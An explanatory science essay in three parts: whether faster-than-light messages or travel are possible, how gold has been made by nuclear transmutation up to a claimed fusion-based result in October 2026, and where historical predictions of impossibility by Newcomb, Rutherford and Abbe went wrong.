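A message need not have mass, so the energy argument does not apply to it. The argument against faster-than-light messages is that they would let people send messages into their own past.

Suppose Alice stays on Earth while Bob flies away at 0.5c, and each has a transmitter whose signals travel at 4c relative to the transmitter. Alice sends a message that catches up with Bob one year later, when he is four light-years away. Bob replies at once. The laws of physics are the same on his ship as on Earth, so his reply travels at 4c relative to him.

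To find out when the reply reaches Alice, we need to convert Bob's measurements into hers. If Bob finds that a signal covers a distance Δx′ in a time Δt′, Alice's figures are

Δt = γ(Δt′ + vΔx′/c²) and Δx = γ(Δx′ + vΔt′).

The reply travels back towards Earth at 4c, so Δx′ = −4cΔt′. With v = 0.5c, the equations give Δt = −γΔt′ and Δx = −3.5cγΔt′. The reply must cover the four light-years to Earth, so γΔt′ is 4/3.5, or 8/7 of a year. Δt is therefore −8/7 of a year, which means that by Alice's clock the reply arrives 8/7 of a year before Bob sends it. He sends it one year after her message left, so it reaches her one-seventh of a year, or about 52 days, before she sent the message.

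Now suppose Alice decides to send the message if and only if she has not received a reply. If she sends it, a reply has already come, so she does not send it. If she does not send it, no reply comes, so she sends it.

For signals of speed u, the reply arrives before the original message was sent whenever Alice and Bob are separating faster than 2u/(1 + u²/c²), which is 0.47c for signals at 4c. This threshold is below c for every u greater than c, so any faster-than-light signal that worked the same way for everyone could produce the paradox. But the paradox requires a two-way exchange, and Perepelitsa argues that no one-way signal can violate causality.

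Einstein discussed a version of this argument in 1907. He saw no logical contradiction in an effect coming before its cause, but he thought the idea conflicted so completely with experience that this was enough to show faster-than-light signals were impossible.

Some physicists think the ban is weaker than textbooks suggest. In *Faster-than-c signals, special relativity, and causality*, Liberati, Sonego and Visser (2001) argue that special relativity doesn't by itself exclude such signals, and that the threat to causality depends on how they propagate. If every signal travelled at 4c relative to Earth, whoever sent it, Bob's reply would take one year and reach Alice two years after she sent her message, so there would be no paradox. But Earth would then have a special status in the laws of physics, which contradicts Einstein's assumption.

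A less drastic case is the Scharnhorst effect, a prediction that light moves slightly faster than c between two metal plates that are extremely close together, though by far too little to measure. Liberati and colleagues find that this effect doesn't automatically violate causality. Geroch (2010) goes further in *Faster Than Light?* and argues that relativity with faster-than-light signals would be as acceptable a theory as relativity without them.

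These arguments are right that relativity alone does not rule out faster-than-light travel. Ruling it out also requires the premise that people cannot affect their own past, which is very plausible but not a theorem. But none of these arguments describes a device that could send a usable message faster than light, and nobody has observed such a signal.

### Why entanglement sends no message

Quantum entanglement can seem to allow faster-than-light signalling. Physicists can produce pairs of photons whose polarisations are linked, so that if Alice and Bob put their photons through filters set at the same angle, either both photons pass or neither does, however far apart the filters are. Kaku's article in Prospect describes a disturbance to one such particle as "immediately transmitted to the other", which sounds like a signal.

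Bob cannot read anything from it, though. Alice's photon passes her filter half the time, at random, and she can't influence which half. If Bob's filter is at an angle θ to hers, his photon passes with probability cos²θ when hers has passed and sin²θ when hers has not. His overall chance is

½cos²θ + ½sin²θ = ½.

Alice's angle drops out of the probabilities for Bob's results, so he gets the same even split whatever angle she chooses, and also if she measures nothing. The no-communication theorem shows that for every entangled state and every measurement, Alice's choice has no effect on the statistics of Bob's results. Alice and Bob can discover the correlation between their results only by comparing them, which requires a signal that travels no faster than light.

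Quantum teleportation has the same limitation, because the receiver can't recover the teleported state without an ordinary message about the sender's measurement. The Vienna group that teleported a photon across the Danube sent that message by microwave.

In the early 1980s the physicist Nick Herbert proposed a way round this. If Bob could make many copies of his photon, he could measure them at different angles and work out which angle Alice had used. William Wootters and Wojciech Zurek, and separately Dennis Dieks, then proved in 1982 that no device can perfectly copy an unknown quantum state.

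### Reaching a distant star soon

Relativity allows short journeys to distant stars if the traveller's own clock is the one that counts, because time passes more slowly on a fast ship than on Earth. Suppose a ship sets out for Alpha Centauri, 4.37 light-years away. It accelerates at a steady 1 g, which gives the passengers their normal weight, until it is halfway there. It then turns round and brakes at 1 g. If D is the distance and g the acceleration, the times are

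ship time = (2c/g) arcosh(1 + gD/2c²)

Earth time = 2√((D/2c)² + D/g).

Since c/g is about 0.97 years, the trip takes about 3.6 years by the ship's clocks and 6 years by Earth's, with a top speed of 0.95c. The passengers experience less time than light would take by Earth's clocks, but a light beam that left with them would arrive 1.6 years ahead of them.

The effect grows quickly with distance. The physicist Edwin McMillan calculated that a ship accelerating steadily could travel 1.2 billion light-years in 21 years. *General formalism, classification, and demystification of the current warp-drive spacetimes* (Barzegar, Buchert and Vigneron, 2026) cites this example but describes the 21 years as time measured on Earth. At 1 g they can only be time on the ship, while 1.2 billion years would pass on Earth.

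No physical law forbids the trip at 1 g, but the fuel it needs puts it out of practical reach. The best possible rocket would turn all of its fuel into light and fire it backwards. Even this rocket would have to leave for Alpha Centauri with 40 times the mass that arrives, and nobody knows how to build an engine remotely like it. The ship could carry less fuel by collecting some on the way or being pushed by a laser at home, but neither would be easy at 0.95c.

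Under special relativity, a round trip to a destination at distance D takes at least 2D/c as measured by a clock at home, where c is the speed of light. For Alpha Centauri, that is 8.7 years. Returning sooner would require the curving or stretching of space and time described by general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity.

### Wormholes and warp drives

In general relativity, nothing can overtake light locally, but distances can change while light is travelling. Galaxies far enough away recede from us faster than light because the space between expands, though no galaxy overtakes a light beam beside it.

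Wormholes would shorten the journey instead. In 1988, Michael Morris and Kip Thorne worked out what a wormhole would need for a person to pass through it. Light rays that converge as they enter one mouth have to spread out as they leave the other. Ordinary matter bends light rays together, so the throat needs something that pushes them apart. *Obstructions to Traversable Wormholes in Einstein-Dirac Theory* (2026) states the requirement precisely: for some light rays that pass through, the energy density plus the pressure along the ray must add up to less than zero over the whole path.

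The amount of energy is also enormous. *Quantum backreaction and stability of topological wormholes* (2026) estimates that a wormhole with a radius of 1 metre would take about 2 × 10⁴³ joules, the energy equivalent of the mass of 37 Earths.

The warp drive needs no tunnel. In *The warp drive* (1994), Alcubierre described a bubble of flat space that contains a ship, with space contracting in front of the bubble and expanding behind it. The geometry is

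ds² = −dt² + (dx − v f dt)² + dy² + dz²  (with c = 1),

where v is the speed of the bubble and f is 1 inside the bubble and 0 far away. A ship at the centre moves with dx = v dt, so the bracket vanishes and ds² = −dt². The ship's clock therefore agrees with clocks far away, however large v is, and the passengers are in free fall and feel no acceleration. If the bubble speeds up for half of the trip and slows down for the other half, the whole trip takes about 2√(D/a), where a is the bubble's acceleration as seen from outside. Reaching Alpha Centauri in a month would take an acceleration of about 2,400 g, and the passengers would be weightless throughout.

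Light inside the warp bubble is carried along with it, so the ship never overtakes a light beam beside it. *Warp Drives and Closed Timelike Curves* (2023) calls this a loophole in general relativity, because the theory restricts how objects move through space but does not limit space itself in this way.

### What negative energy means

Physicists usually use Einstein's equations to calculate the curvature that matter causes, but they can also choose any geometry and calculate what matter it would need. Alcubierre started with the geometry and found that the wall of his bubble would need a negative energy density, meaning it would contain less energy than empty space.

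Small amounts of negative energy seem to exist. In the Casimir effect, two metal plates close together reduce the zero-point energy of the empty space between them. Alcubierre mentioned this effect as a reason not to dismiss his idea. But for plates a thousandth of a millimetre apart, the energy density is only about −0.0004 joules per cubic metre.

A warp bubble would need far more negative energy. José Natário showed in 2001 that a bubble could move without space expanding or contracting. Bolívar, Vasilev and Abellán (2026), in *Zero expansion is not free*, calculate the negative energy in bubbles of this type. For a bubble with a radius of 100 metres and a wall 10 metres thick, moving at a tenth of the speed of light, it is equivalent to about 30 per cent of the Sun's mass. It grows with the square of the speed, so at light speed it would be about 30 times the Sun's mass. Most of it comes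 from sideways shear as space flows around the bubble through its thin wall, which earlier estimates had overlooked. Bolívar and colleagues describe their figure as a measure of how badly the bubble violates the usual conditions on matter, not as the energy needed to build one.

Those usual conditions are called energy conditions. The weak energy condition requires that every observer, whatever their motion, measures an energy density of zero or more. The null energy condition is less demanding, and for most kinds of matter it requires only that the energy density plus the pressure in any direction is never negative. Two stricter conditions, the strong and the dominant, limit pressure further. Matter that violates the null condition violates all the others.

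Energy conditions are assumptions about what matter is like, not laws of nature like energy conservation. The accelerating expansion of the universe already appears to violate the strong condition, and quantum effects can violate the weak and null conditions on tiny scales. So a proof that a warp drive violates these conditions rules it out less firmly than the first law of thermodynamics rules out Bhāskara's wheel.

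### Warp drives without negative energy?

Several physicists have claimed that warp drives can work without negative energy. In *Hyper-Fast Positive Energy Warp Drives* (2022), Lentz summarised his design for a faster-than-light bubble that he said satisfies the weak energy condition. But the class of positive-energy warp drives that Bobrick and Martire described in *Introducing Physical Warp Drives* (2021) travels slower than light. They also argued that every warp drive is a shell of material that coasts and therefore needs propulsion.

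Santiago, Schuster and Visser (2021), in *Generic warp drives violate the null energy condition*, found two problems with such claims. The first is that the claims relied on energy densities checked only for observers who float along with the warp field. Moving observers measure a mixture of energy and tension, so they can find a negative density where others find a positive one. For example, if a material has a positive energy density and a tension four times as large, someone at rest in it measures positive energy, but someone crossing it at 0.8c measures a negative density more than four times as large. The weak condition has to hold for both observers, so this material violates it.

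The other problem is that energy is negative somewhere even for the floating observers. Santiago and colleagues split the energy density into two parts. One part adds up to zero over all of space if the warp field fades quickly enough with distance, and the other is never positive. The total is therefore zero or less, so positive energy in one place requires negative energy in another. *Violations of the Weak Energy Condition for Lentz Warp Drives* (2025) checked Lentz's design directly and found regions of negative energy density.

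*Observer-robust energy condition verification for warp drive spacetimes* (2026) describes the proof's limits. The proof covers only the family of geometries that Natário defined, which includes nearly all published warp drives, and its conclusion about the null condition needs extra assumptions. In 1998, Ken Olum proved a broader theorem about faster-than-light travel that does not depend on the design of the bubble. Given a mild technical assumption, any route that gets a traveller to a destination sooner than all neighbouring routes violates the weak energy condition.

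In *Constant Velocity Physical Warp Drive Solution*, Fuchs, Helmerich and colleagues (2024) describe a warp drive that is outside Natário's family and travels slower than light. It is a heavy shell of ordinary positive-energy matter that drags the space inside it slightly in the direction of travel. Simulated light rays sent through the shell in opposite directions had travel times that differed by 7.6 nanoseconds, whereas in a plain shell the times would be equal. In a numerical check with many simulated observers, the shell satisfied all four energy conditions.

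The shell has 2.365 times the mass of Jupiter and an outer radius of 20 metres, which makes it more than half a million times as dense as an atomic nucleus. It travels at about 0.04c and would take 109 years to reach Alpha Centauri. Fuchs and colleagues have not found a way to accelerate it, and they call this one of the main open problems in the field. Barzegar and colleagues list the design among those whose authors ignored valid criticisms by Santiago's group. They also think many warp drive papers have mathematical faults unrelated to negative energy, such as in how they define mass.

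Work on slower shells continues. *Exact radial stability threshold for a Minkowski-Schwarzschild thin shell* (2026) calculates that a thin shell of this kind becomes unstable if its radius is less than about 1.2 times that of a black hole of the same mass. The stability of these shells is a reasonable question about gravity, but a stable shell would reach a star no sooner than a rocket travelling at the same speed.

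The faster designs face obstacles besides negative energy. Barzegar and colleagues review earlier work which found that quantum theory would confine the negative energy to walls almost as thin as the smallest length that has physical meaning, and that radiation would build up at one edge of the bubble and probably destroy it. The crew also could not steer, because no signal from the ship could reach the front wall. Someone travelling slower than light would have to lay out the bubble's path in advance.

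The message paradox applies here too. Alcubierre thought a similar geometry could probably let a traveller return before leaving, and a wormhole would do the same if one mouth moved relative to the other. Stephen Hawking conjectured in 1992 that the laws of physics always prevent this, but nobody has proved it.

### A verdict on each goal

Relativity rules out accelerating an object past the speed of light, because that would take infinite energy. Particle accelerators have tested relativity's formula for that energy at speeds within a few metres per second of c.

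Physical law very probably also rules out sending a message faster than light by any method, although the argument assumes that nobody can change the past. Entanglement cannot transmit such a message even if that assumption is false. The remaining doubt comes mostly from wormholes and warp drives, since anything that could carry a traveller faster than light could also carry a message.

Relativity allows a traveller to reach a distant star in a short time by their own clock, but no engine now imaginable could make the trip practical. Whether a traveller could outpace light as measured by clocks at home is harder to settle. Kaku's Class II seems too optimistic a category for faster-than-light travel through wormholes, which would take astronomical amounts of negative energy, seen so far only in traces, and would probably permit time travel. No established law forbids such travel outright,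 and settling the question will probably take a quantum theory of gravity, which physicists do not yet have.

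## Did anyone ever achieve the alchemists' goal of making gold?

Physicists have made gold from other elements, but never by the alchemists' method and so far only in trace amounts. The alchemists hoped to make gold in quantity from cheaper metals such as lead, copper and mercury, using furnaces and reagents. Many searched for the philosopher's stone, a pinch of which would supposedly turn a crucible of base metal into gold.

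### Why the alchemists expected to succeed

Aristotle taught that all matter consists of earth, water, air and fire, which can change into one another. Arabic writings under the name of Jabir ibn Hayyan, from about the 9th century, added that every metal was a mixture of two principles called sulphur and mercury, which were not quite the ordinary substances of those names. Metals differed only in the purity and proportions of this mixture, which were perfect in gold. On this theory, lead had not finished ripening in the ground, and a furnace might complete in weeks a process that took centuries in nature.

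Some workshop processes seemed to show that one metal could become another. Copper heated with a zinc ore became yellow brass. An iron rod left in a solution of copper sulphate seemed to turn into copper, because copper from the solution coated it. Refiners who burned away lead often found a little silver, which had been in the lead from the start. According to CERN's *ALICE detects the conversion of lead into gold at the LHC*, lead may have attracted alchemists partly because its density is similar to gold's. But gold is 70 per cent denser, so anyone with a balance could tell the two apart.

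In the 11th century the Persian philosopher Avicenna argued that craftsmen could imitate the colour of gold but could not change one metal into another. England still took transmutation seriously enough to make "multiplying" gold a felony in 1404. Parliament repealed the law in 1689, after lobbying by the chemist Robert Boyle, who thought transmutation was possible.

A century later Antoine Lavoisier listed gold, lead and mercury as elements because no chemist had broken them down into anything simpler. Like the Paris Academy's ban on perpetual motion, this was a sound judgement based on repeated failures that nobody could yet explain.

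### Why chemistry cannot make gold

Chemical reactions cannot turn another metal into gold because they rearrange only an atom's outer electrons, and the number of protons in the nucleus determines which element the atom is. Gold has 79 protons, mercury 80 and lead 82. Removing one proton from mercury-198, whose nucleus has 198 protons and neutrons, would leave gold-197, the only stable form of gold. This takes about 7.1 million electronvolts (an electronvolt is the energy an electron gains in crossing one volt), while burning a carbon atom releases about 4.

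Heat does not help. In a furnace at 1,100 °C the typical thermal energy kT is about 0.12 electronvolts. The chance that random heat concentrates 7.1 million electronvolts on one nucleus is roughly

e^(−7,100,000/0.12),

or one in a number with 26 million digits. A tonne of mercury contains about 3 × 10²⁷ atoms, which is a number with only 28 digits. Like a machine that runs on heat from the sea, the furnace fails because the odds are hopeless. A better reagent would still act only on the electrons.

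This excludes the alchemists' route, but it leaves the goal open to anyone who can deliver millions of electronvolts to a single nucleus.

### From thorium to gold

Some elements change into others on their own. In 1901 Ernest Rutherford and Frederick Soddy, working in Montreal, found that the radioactive metal thorium gives off a gas that is chemically unlike thorium. They then separated from thorium a tiny amount of another substance, thorium X, which carried much of the radioactivity. Over the next few weeks thorium X lost its radioactivity, while the thorium it came from recovered its own. In 1902 they explained this by proposing that thorium atoms were constantly turning into thorium X. Soddy later recalled that when he called this transmutation, Rutherford told him to avoid the word because people would take them for alchemists.

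Radioactivity would have been little use to an alchemist, since heating a radioactive element does not speed up its decay. Thorium's decay chain also ends in lead, not gold.

Rutherford reported the first artificial transmutation in 1919. He sent alpha particles, the helium nuclei that some radioactive substances emit, through nitrogen and saw flashes on a screen too far away for alpha particles to reach. He concluded that they had knocked hydrogen nuclei, or protons, out of the nitrogen. In 1925 Patrick Blackett photographed about 400,000 tracks of alpha particles in nitrogen and found eight in which a nitrogen nucleus had absorbed the particle, thrown out a proton and become oxygen. Such low success rates were one reason Rutherford later dismissed atomic power.

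Adolf Miethe, a photochemist in Berlin, announced in 1924 that he had found gold in mercury lamps after running a current through them. Physicists then believed that nuclei contained electrons as well as protons, so a mercury nucleus that absorbed an electron would have become gold. But his lamps ran at about 170 volts, which gives an electron about 1/40,000 of the energy needed to remove a proton from mercury. The chemist Otto Hönigschmid found that Miethe's gold had the atomic weight of ordinary gold, about 197, while gold made from mercury in this way would have averaged about 200. Other laboratories, including Fritz Haber's, traced the gold to impurities. Mercury often contains a little gold, and ordinary distillation does not remove all of it.

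The discovery of the neutron in 1932 gave physicists a better tool than the alpha particle, which the 80 protons in a mercury nucleus repel strongly. A neutron has no charge and can get in easily. In 1941 Rubby Sherr, Kenneth Bainbridge and Herbert Anderson bombarded mercury with fast neutrons at Harvard and found radioactive gold in it. Sometimes a neutron knocks out a proton and takes its place, turning mercury-198 into gold-198. Half of this gold turns back into mercury within 2.7 days.

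A fast neutron can also knock another neutron out of a mercury nucleus, leaving mercury-197. In *Self-subsidizing Mercury Remediation with Fusion Reactors*, Parisi and Azad (2026) credit the Harvard group with first observing this reaction. Mercury-197 always decays into gold-197, which is stable, so the Harvard mercury must also have gained some atoms of stable gold, though far too few to see. Popular accounts often omit this and say that all the gold was radioactive.

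Nuclear reactors soon supplied many more neutrons. In the 1940s the US National Bureau of Standards used them to turn gold into mercury, having gold irradiated to obtain tens of milligrams of pure mercury-198 for lamps whose light could serve as a standard of length.

Around 1980 Glenn Seaborg's group at Berkeley made gold from bismuth, which has 83 protons to gold's 79. They fired carbon and neon nuclei at bismuth foil at a large fraction of the speed of light, and some of the bismuth nuclei lost four protons and a varying number of neutrons. The researchers identified the gold by the radiation from its unstable isotopes. Some stable gold-197 must also have been present, but it gives off no radiation and there was too little to detect in other ways. Seaborg estimated that gold made this way would cost more than a quadrillion dollars an ounce, nearly two trillion times the market price at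 the time of about $560.

### Gold from near misses at CERN

The Large Hadron Collider makes gold as a by-product. For part of most years it accelerates two beams of lead nuclei in opposite directions, and many nuclei pass close to each other without touching. Each has 82 protons, and at almost the speed of light its electric field flattens into a short, intense pulse that acts on a passing nucleus like a flash of very energetic light. The nucleus absorbs some of the energy and emits neutrons and sometimes protons. If it loses three protons, it becomes gold.

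The ALICE Collaboration (2024), in *Proton emission in ultraperipheral Pb–Pb collisions at √sNN=5.02 TeV*, measured how often lead nuclei turn into gold in near misses. The researchers could not detect the gold itself, so they counted the emitted protons and neutrons with detectors 112.5 metres to either side of the collision point. From about two million events recorded in 2018, they calculated a cross-section (the effective target area) of 6.8 ± 2.2 barns for losing three protons and at least one neutron, where a barn is 10⁻²⁸ square metres. The cross-section for direct hits between lead nuclei is 7.67 barns, so the collider makes gold nuclei almost as often as these hits occur.

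The uncertainty is about a third because the signals for one, two and three protons overlap. Treating the loss of three protons as evidence of a gold nucleus depends on a computer model, but the model's predictions for gold agree with earlier, lower-energy experiments at CERN that identified the gold nuclei directly, so the inference seems safe.

The Wigner Research Centre for Physics gives a total of 86 billion gold nuclei from the collider's four main experiments between 2015 and 2018. Together they would weigh 29 picograms, or trillionths of a gram. According to heise online's *From lead atoms*, the current rate is about 89,000 nuclei a second. A gram of gold contains about 3.06 × 10²¹ atoms, so making one would take

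3.06 × 10²¹ / 89,000 ≈ 3.4 × 10¹⁶ seconds,

or about 1.1 billion years of continuous running. Even then there would be nothing to collect, because the nuclei hit the beam pipe or other equipment and break apart within a fraction of a second. Most of them are unstable anyway. To leave gold-197, a lead-208 nucleus has to lose eight neutrons as well as the three protons.

### Gold from a fusion power station

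Marathon Fusion, a San Francisco company, has a serious proposal for making gold by the tonne. Its researchers Rutkowski, Harter and Parisi (2025) propose in *Scalable Chrysopoeia via (n, 2n) Reactions Driven by Deuterium-Tritium Fusion Neutrons* to obtain it from a reaction that a fusion power station would need anyway.

Most designs for such a station fuse deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen, and each fusion releases a neutron with 14.1 million electronvolts of energy. Tritium is scarce, so the station must make its own by letting the neutrons strike lithium in a layer around the reactor called the blanket. A slow neutron captured in lithium makes only one tritium nucleus, and some neutrons are lost on the way. Designers therefore add a material, usually beryllium or lead, in which one fast neutron knocks loose another.

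Rutkowski and his colleagues would use mercury-198 instead. A neutron with more than about 9 million electronvolts of energy can knock another neutron out of its nucleus, leaving mercury-197, which decays into gold-197 with a half-life of 64 hours. Because gold is a different element, chemical methods could then separate it from the mercury.

The team simulated a station that produces 1,500 megawatts of heat. In the simulation, it made 2,953 kilograms of gold a year, or about 2 tonnes per gigawatt of heat. It produced a little over half a gold atom for every fusion neutron and 1.19 tritium nuclei for each one it burned. Kitco's *Cracking the alchemist's code* (2025) quotes the company's figure of 5 tonnes a year per gigawatt of electricity, which is the same estimate, because generating a gigawatt of electricity takes about 2.5 gigawatts of heat. The world's mines produced 3,300 tonnes of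 gold in 2024, so a few such stations would hardly affect the price.

These are simulated yields, and nobody has built a fusion power station. Even if somebody did, getting enough mercury would be a problem. The simulated blanket holds 622 tonnes of mercury-198 and turns less than 0.5 per cent of it into gold each year. Only a tenth of natural mercury is mercury-198, so filling one blanket would take more than 6,000 tonnes of natural mercury. Rutkowski and colleagues estimate that existing stocks and waste could supply 14,000 tonnes over ten years, enough for two stations of this design. They expect that much more compact reactors could manage with a few tonnes of mercury-198. The Max Planck Society also thinks that limited mercury supplies would restrict gold production to a small number of reactors.

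The gold would be slightly radioactive at first. Any mercury-196 left in the blanket would produce gold-195, which has a half-life of 186 days, and the simulated station made 289 grams of gold-195 in a year. Rutkowski and colleagues calculate that the gold would have to be stored for 13.7 years before it no longer needed to be labeled as radioactive. After 17.7 years, an ounce of it would be less radioactive than a banana. Removing nine-tenths of the mercury-196 beforehand would shorten the wait by about 1.7 years.

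They do not consider this a major obstacle, since much of the world's gold sits in vaults. They value the output at $300 million a year, slightly more than the electricity would earn at $50 per megawatt-hour. But at the 8 per cent discount rate they use for the station, a dollar that arrives 17.7 years late is worth only 26 cents today. The proposal therefore depends partly on finding buyers who will pay nearly full price for gold that they cannot yet sell as jewellery.

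The company's later papers changed the plan. *Isotope Production in Fusion Systems* (2025) proposes that small fusion machines first make products such as medical isotopes, which are worth much more per neutron. Making gold would be profitable only once larger machines worked well enough to sell electricity too. Parisi and Azad calculate that a much more intense stream of neutrons could also turn the heavier forms of mercury into gold by knocking out one neutron after another. Ordinary mercury would then yield about 15 tonnes of gold over 30 years for each gigawatt of heat, compared with 44 tonnes from mercury enriched in mercury-198. They assume a gold price of $175,000 a kilogram. By late October 2026 the market price had fallen to about $4,009 an ounce (NDTV Profit, *Gold From Mercury?*, 2026), or about $129,000 a kilogram.

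### The claim of October 2026

On 21 October 2026, Marathon Fusion (2026) announced on X that it had turned mercury into stable gold the month before, "beating CERN's record by a factor of 10". EconoTimes' *Marathon Fusion Claims Mercury-to-Gold Test, but Gives No Yield* (2026) notes that the company did not say how much gold it had made or which CERN figure it meant.

The company published gamma-ray spectra with peaks that it attributed to mercury-197 and gold-197. Stable gold emits no gamma rays, but a gold nucleus that has just formed from mercury-197 often releases surplus energy as a gamma ray. Such peaks would be good evidence that the reaction took place. As Business Today's *Mercury to gold* explains, they do not by themselves show how much gold was made, how pure it was or whether the process could work on a commercial scale.

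Nobody has independently confirmed the claim, but it is easy to believe because it relies on the same reaction observed at Harvard in 1941. Parisi and Azad also cite a 1969 measurement on mercury that used neutrons of 14.1 million electronvolts, the energy they have when produced by fusion. That experiment almost certainly made a little stable gold too.

CERN's record is also easy to beat. Given the cross-section that Parisi and Azad report, about one in 120 fusion neutrons crossing a centimetre of ordinary mercury produces an atom of mercury-197. Making 860 billion atoms, ten times CERN's total from 2015 to 2018, would take about 10¹⁴ neutrons. The company hopes to hit a small target with a trillion neutrons a second, which would take less than two minutes. The resulting 290 picograms of gold would form a grain about three thousandths of a millimetre across.

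### Four ways to ask the gold question

"Will anyone ever make gold?" is a poor forecast question because the answer depends on how much gold, of what kind and at what cost. The alchemists' goal splits into four questions, each harder than the last.

| Question | Answer in October 2026 | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Has anyone turned atoms of another element into gold? | Yes, by 1941 at the latest | Radioactive gold from mercury at Harvard |
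| Has anyone made stable gold? | Yes, by inference | Mercury-197 decays only into gold-197 |
| Has anyone made enough to see? | No, in any of the experiments described above | Their yields were far too small |
| Has anyone made gold at a profit? | No | The only profitable stations are simulated |

A chemist in 1890 who answered "never" to all four would have been wrong about the first two. Everything known about chemical reactions supported that answer, but that evidence covered only one possible method of making gold, and nobody yet knew that the nucleus existed.

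The answer to the third question depends most on its wording. A reactor could probably make a visible speck by a different reaction, in which mercury-196 captures a slow neutron and becomes mercury-197, which decays to gold. A gram of ordinary mercury contains about 1.5 milligrams of mercury-196. If the mercury were spread thinly in a powerful research reactor, half of its mercury-196 would change in about a month, leaving about 0.7 milligrams of gold, a grain 0.4 millimetres across. The answer is therefore yes if the question is whether anyone could make a visible amount, but a question that required a weighed sample with a documented origin would need better evidence than these experiments provide.

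The fourth question is the closest to what the alchemists wanted, and the difficulty is one of engineering. A forecast of when the answer might become yes depends mainly on fusion power, the supply of mercury-198 and the price of gold.

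## When scientists called something impossible and were wrong, where was the mistake?

In most of the famous cases, scientists had the physics right but made a mistake when they used it to predict what was possible. The chemists who ruled out transmutation, for example, knew that chemical reactions could not change one element into another, but wrongly assumed that nothing else could. Other scientists treated a quantity as fixed when designers could change it, overlooked an assumption behind a theorem, or could not have known about a mechanism that nobody had discovered yet.

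### A quantity taken as fixed

Simon Newcomb, one of the best-known astronomers in America, argued in *Is the Airship Coming?* (1901) that a flying machine could hardly carry a person. He reasoned that doubling every dimension of a machine multiplies its weight by eight but its wing area by only four, so each square metre of wing has to hold up twice as much. He concluded that the first successful flyer would be made by a watchmaker and would "carry nothing heavier than an insect", and that carrying a man would take "some new metal or some new force".

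In October 1903 Newcomb went further and said it was proven that no combination of known materials, machines and forces could make a practical machine for flying long distances. Eight weeks later Orville and Wilbur Wright flew a machine that weighed about 340 kilograms with its pilot, and their longest flight that day covered 260 metres. Scientific American's *Atwood and his St. Louis-New York Flight* referred to Newcomb's claim when Harry Atwood flew between those cities in stages in 1911.

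Newcomb's figures for weight and area are correct, but lift also grows with the square of the speed. A machine doubled in size needs eight times the lift from four times the wing area, which it gets by flying about 41 per cent faster. Newcomb knew that lift depends on speed, but he left speed out of his comparison. Flying faster does take more power for each kilogram, so large flyers are at a disadvantage. He pointed out that the condor, which weighs much less than a man, struggles to fly after a heavy meal, but a petrol engine delivers far more power per kilogram than a condor's muscles.

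He also assumed that the wing would be a solid sheet, and asked for a metal so stiff and light that a piece 20 metres square and a millimetre thick would be as rigid as a board and weigh no more than a ton. The Wrights needed no new metal. They stretched cloth over light wooden frames and braced the upper and lower wings against each other with wire, so the stiffness came from the shape of the structure.

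Newcomb also worried about landing. In a 1903 passage reprinted in Futility Closet's *Second Thoughts* (2024), he asked how an aviator held up by "speed alone" could stop without falling. An aviator can slow down just above the ground and lose the remaining speed after touching down. Birds had already shown that landing was possible, as had the German engineer Otto Lilienthal, who landed about 2,000 glider flights in the 1890s. Newcomb did not rule out flight for ever. Today in Science History quotes his view that the twentieth century would quite likely find natural forces to carry people between continents faster than a bird. He expected new physics to make this possible, but better engineering did.

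### A route taken for the goal

Ernest Rutherford was the leading expert on the nucleus when he reviewed the subject at Leicester on 11 September 1933. According to Nature's report, *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), he warned that hopes of getting power from transmutation were "the merest moonshine".

Physicists at the time changed nuclei by firing fast particles at them. John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton could accelerate protons to 700,000 electronvolts, enough to split lithium. Each split releases about 17 million electronvolts, so the process would release as much energy as the protons carried if about one in 25 of them split a nucleus. Far fewer than one in a million did, because nearly all the protons lost their energy to electrons before reaching a nucleus.

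Rutherford was right about this route, since nobody has made a power station out of a particle accelerator and a target. In a broadcast lecture that the Hokitika Guardian (1933) reported in November, he said only that there was little prospect of a new source of power "by these processes". He had been less careful at Leicester. *England 1933-1938*, a file of recollections by the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard, includes a fuller text of those remarks from a biography of Rutherford. In them, Rutherford doubts that people will ever control atomic energy well enough for it to have commercial value.

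Szilard read about the speech in a London newspaper. He was thinking about it on a walk when, as he crossed a street, it occurred to him that some element might release two neutrons whenever it absorbed one. In a large enough mass of that element, each reaction would supply the neutrons for the next, without anyone having to fire more. Starting from one neutron, about 80 doublings would split nearly every nucleus in a kilogram of uranium.

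Rutherford already knew of the main ingredient, the neutron, which the same Nature report describes as a very powerful weapon for research. But neither he nor Szilard had a suitable element. Szilard first favoured beryllium because the published masses implied that its nucleus could break up and release energy. The published mass of helium was wrong, however, and beryllium turned out to be stable. The other physicists he approached were unenthusiastic, and Patrick Blackett told him he would have no luck with such fantastic ideas in England. Szilard still applied for a patent in the spring of 1934, and assigned it to the British Admiralty to keep it secret.

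Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found in Berlin in December 1938 that neutrons split uranium, and other physicists soon showed that each split releases more than two neutrons on average. The first chain reaction ran on 2 December 1942. The American Nuclear Society's *80 years ago, Leo Szilard envisioned neutron chain reaction* says the concept worked the first time anyone tried it, but Szilard had spent years pursuing the wrong elements.

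### Assumptions behind a theorem

In 1873 the German physicist Ernst Abbe worked out how fine a detail a light microscope can show. Light from a single point spreads into a blurred spot, and two points closer together than

d = λ/(2n sin α)

merge into one. Here λ is the wavelength, n the refractive index of the material between lens and specimen, and α half the angle of the cone of light that the lens collects. For visible light the limit is about 200 nanometres, roughly a fifth of the length of a bacterium. Newcomb's article of 1901 mentions this limit and takes it for granted that nobody will ever see a molecule.

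Abbe himself wavered. Carmichael's *The Resolution Revolution* quotes him as allowing that "the human genius" may one day find a way past the limit, though with instruments that share only a name with the microscope. But Abbe ended his chapter in the *Bericht über die wissenschaftlichen Apparate auf der Londoner internationalen Ausstellung* (Abbe, Kronecker and colleagues, 1878), a report on an exhibition of instruments, by predicting that efforts with a fundamentally different aim would fail because of the nature of things.

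The limit still holds for a beam of light, as Physics Today's *Chemistry Nobel honors developers of superresolution microscopy* (2014) points out. But it restricts a microscope only if everything inside one blurred spot shines at the same time. Biologists often label cells with fluorescent molecules, which absorb light of one colour and give out another. These molecules can be switched off.

In 1994, Stefan Hell proposed using two lasers. One excites the molecules in a spot of the usual size. The other, shaped like a doughnut, makes the molecules around the edge give up their energy before they can fluoresce, so only those in the middle glow. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Scientific Background on the Nobel Prize in Chemistry 2014* (2014), the width of the glowing region is Abbe's limit divided by √(1 + I/Iₛ), where I is the doughnut beam's peak intensity and Iₛ depends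 on the molecule. A peak intensity 99 times Iₛ makes the spot ten times narrower. Strong beams can damage a specimen, but the Academy regards that as an obstacle that better techniques can remove.

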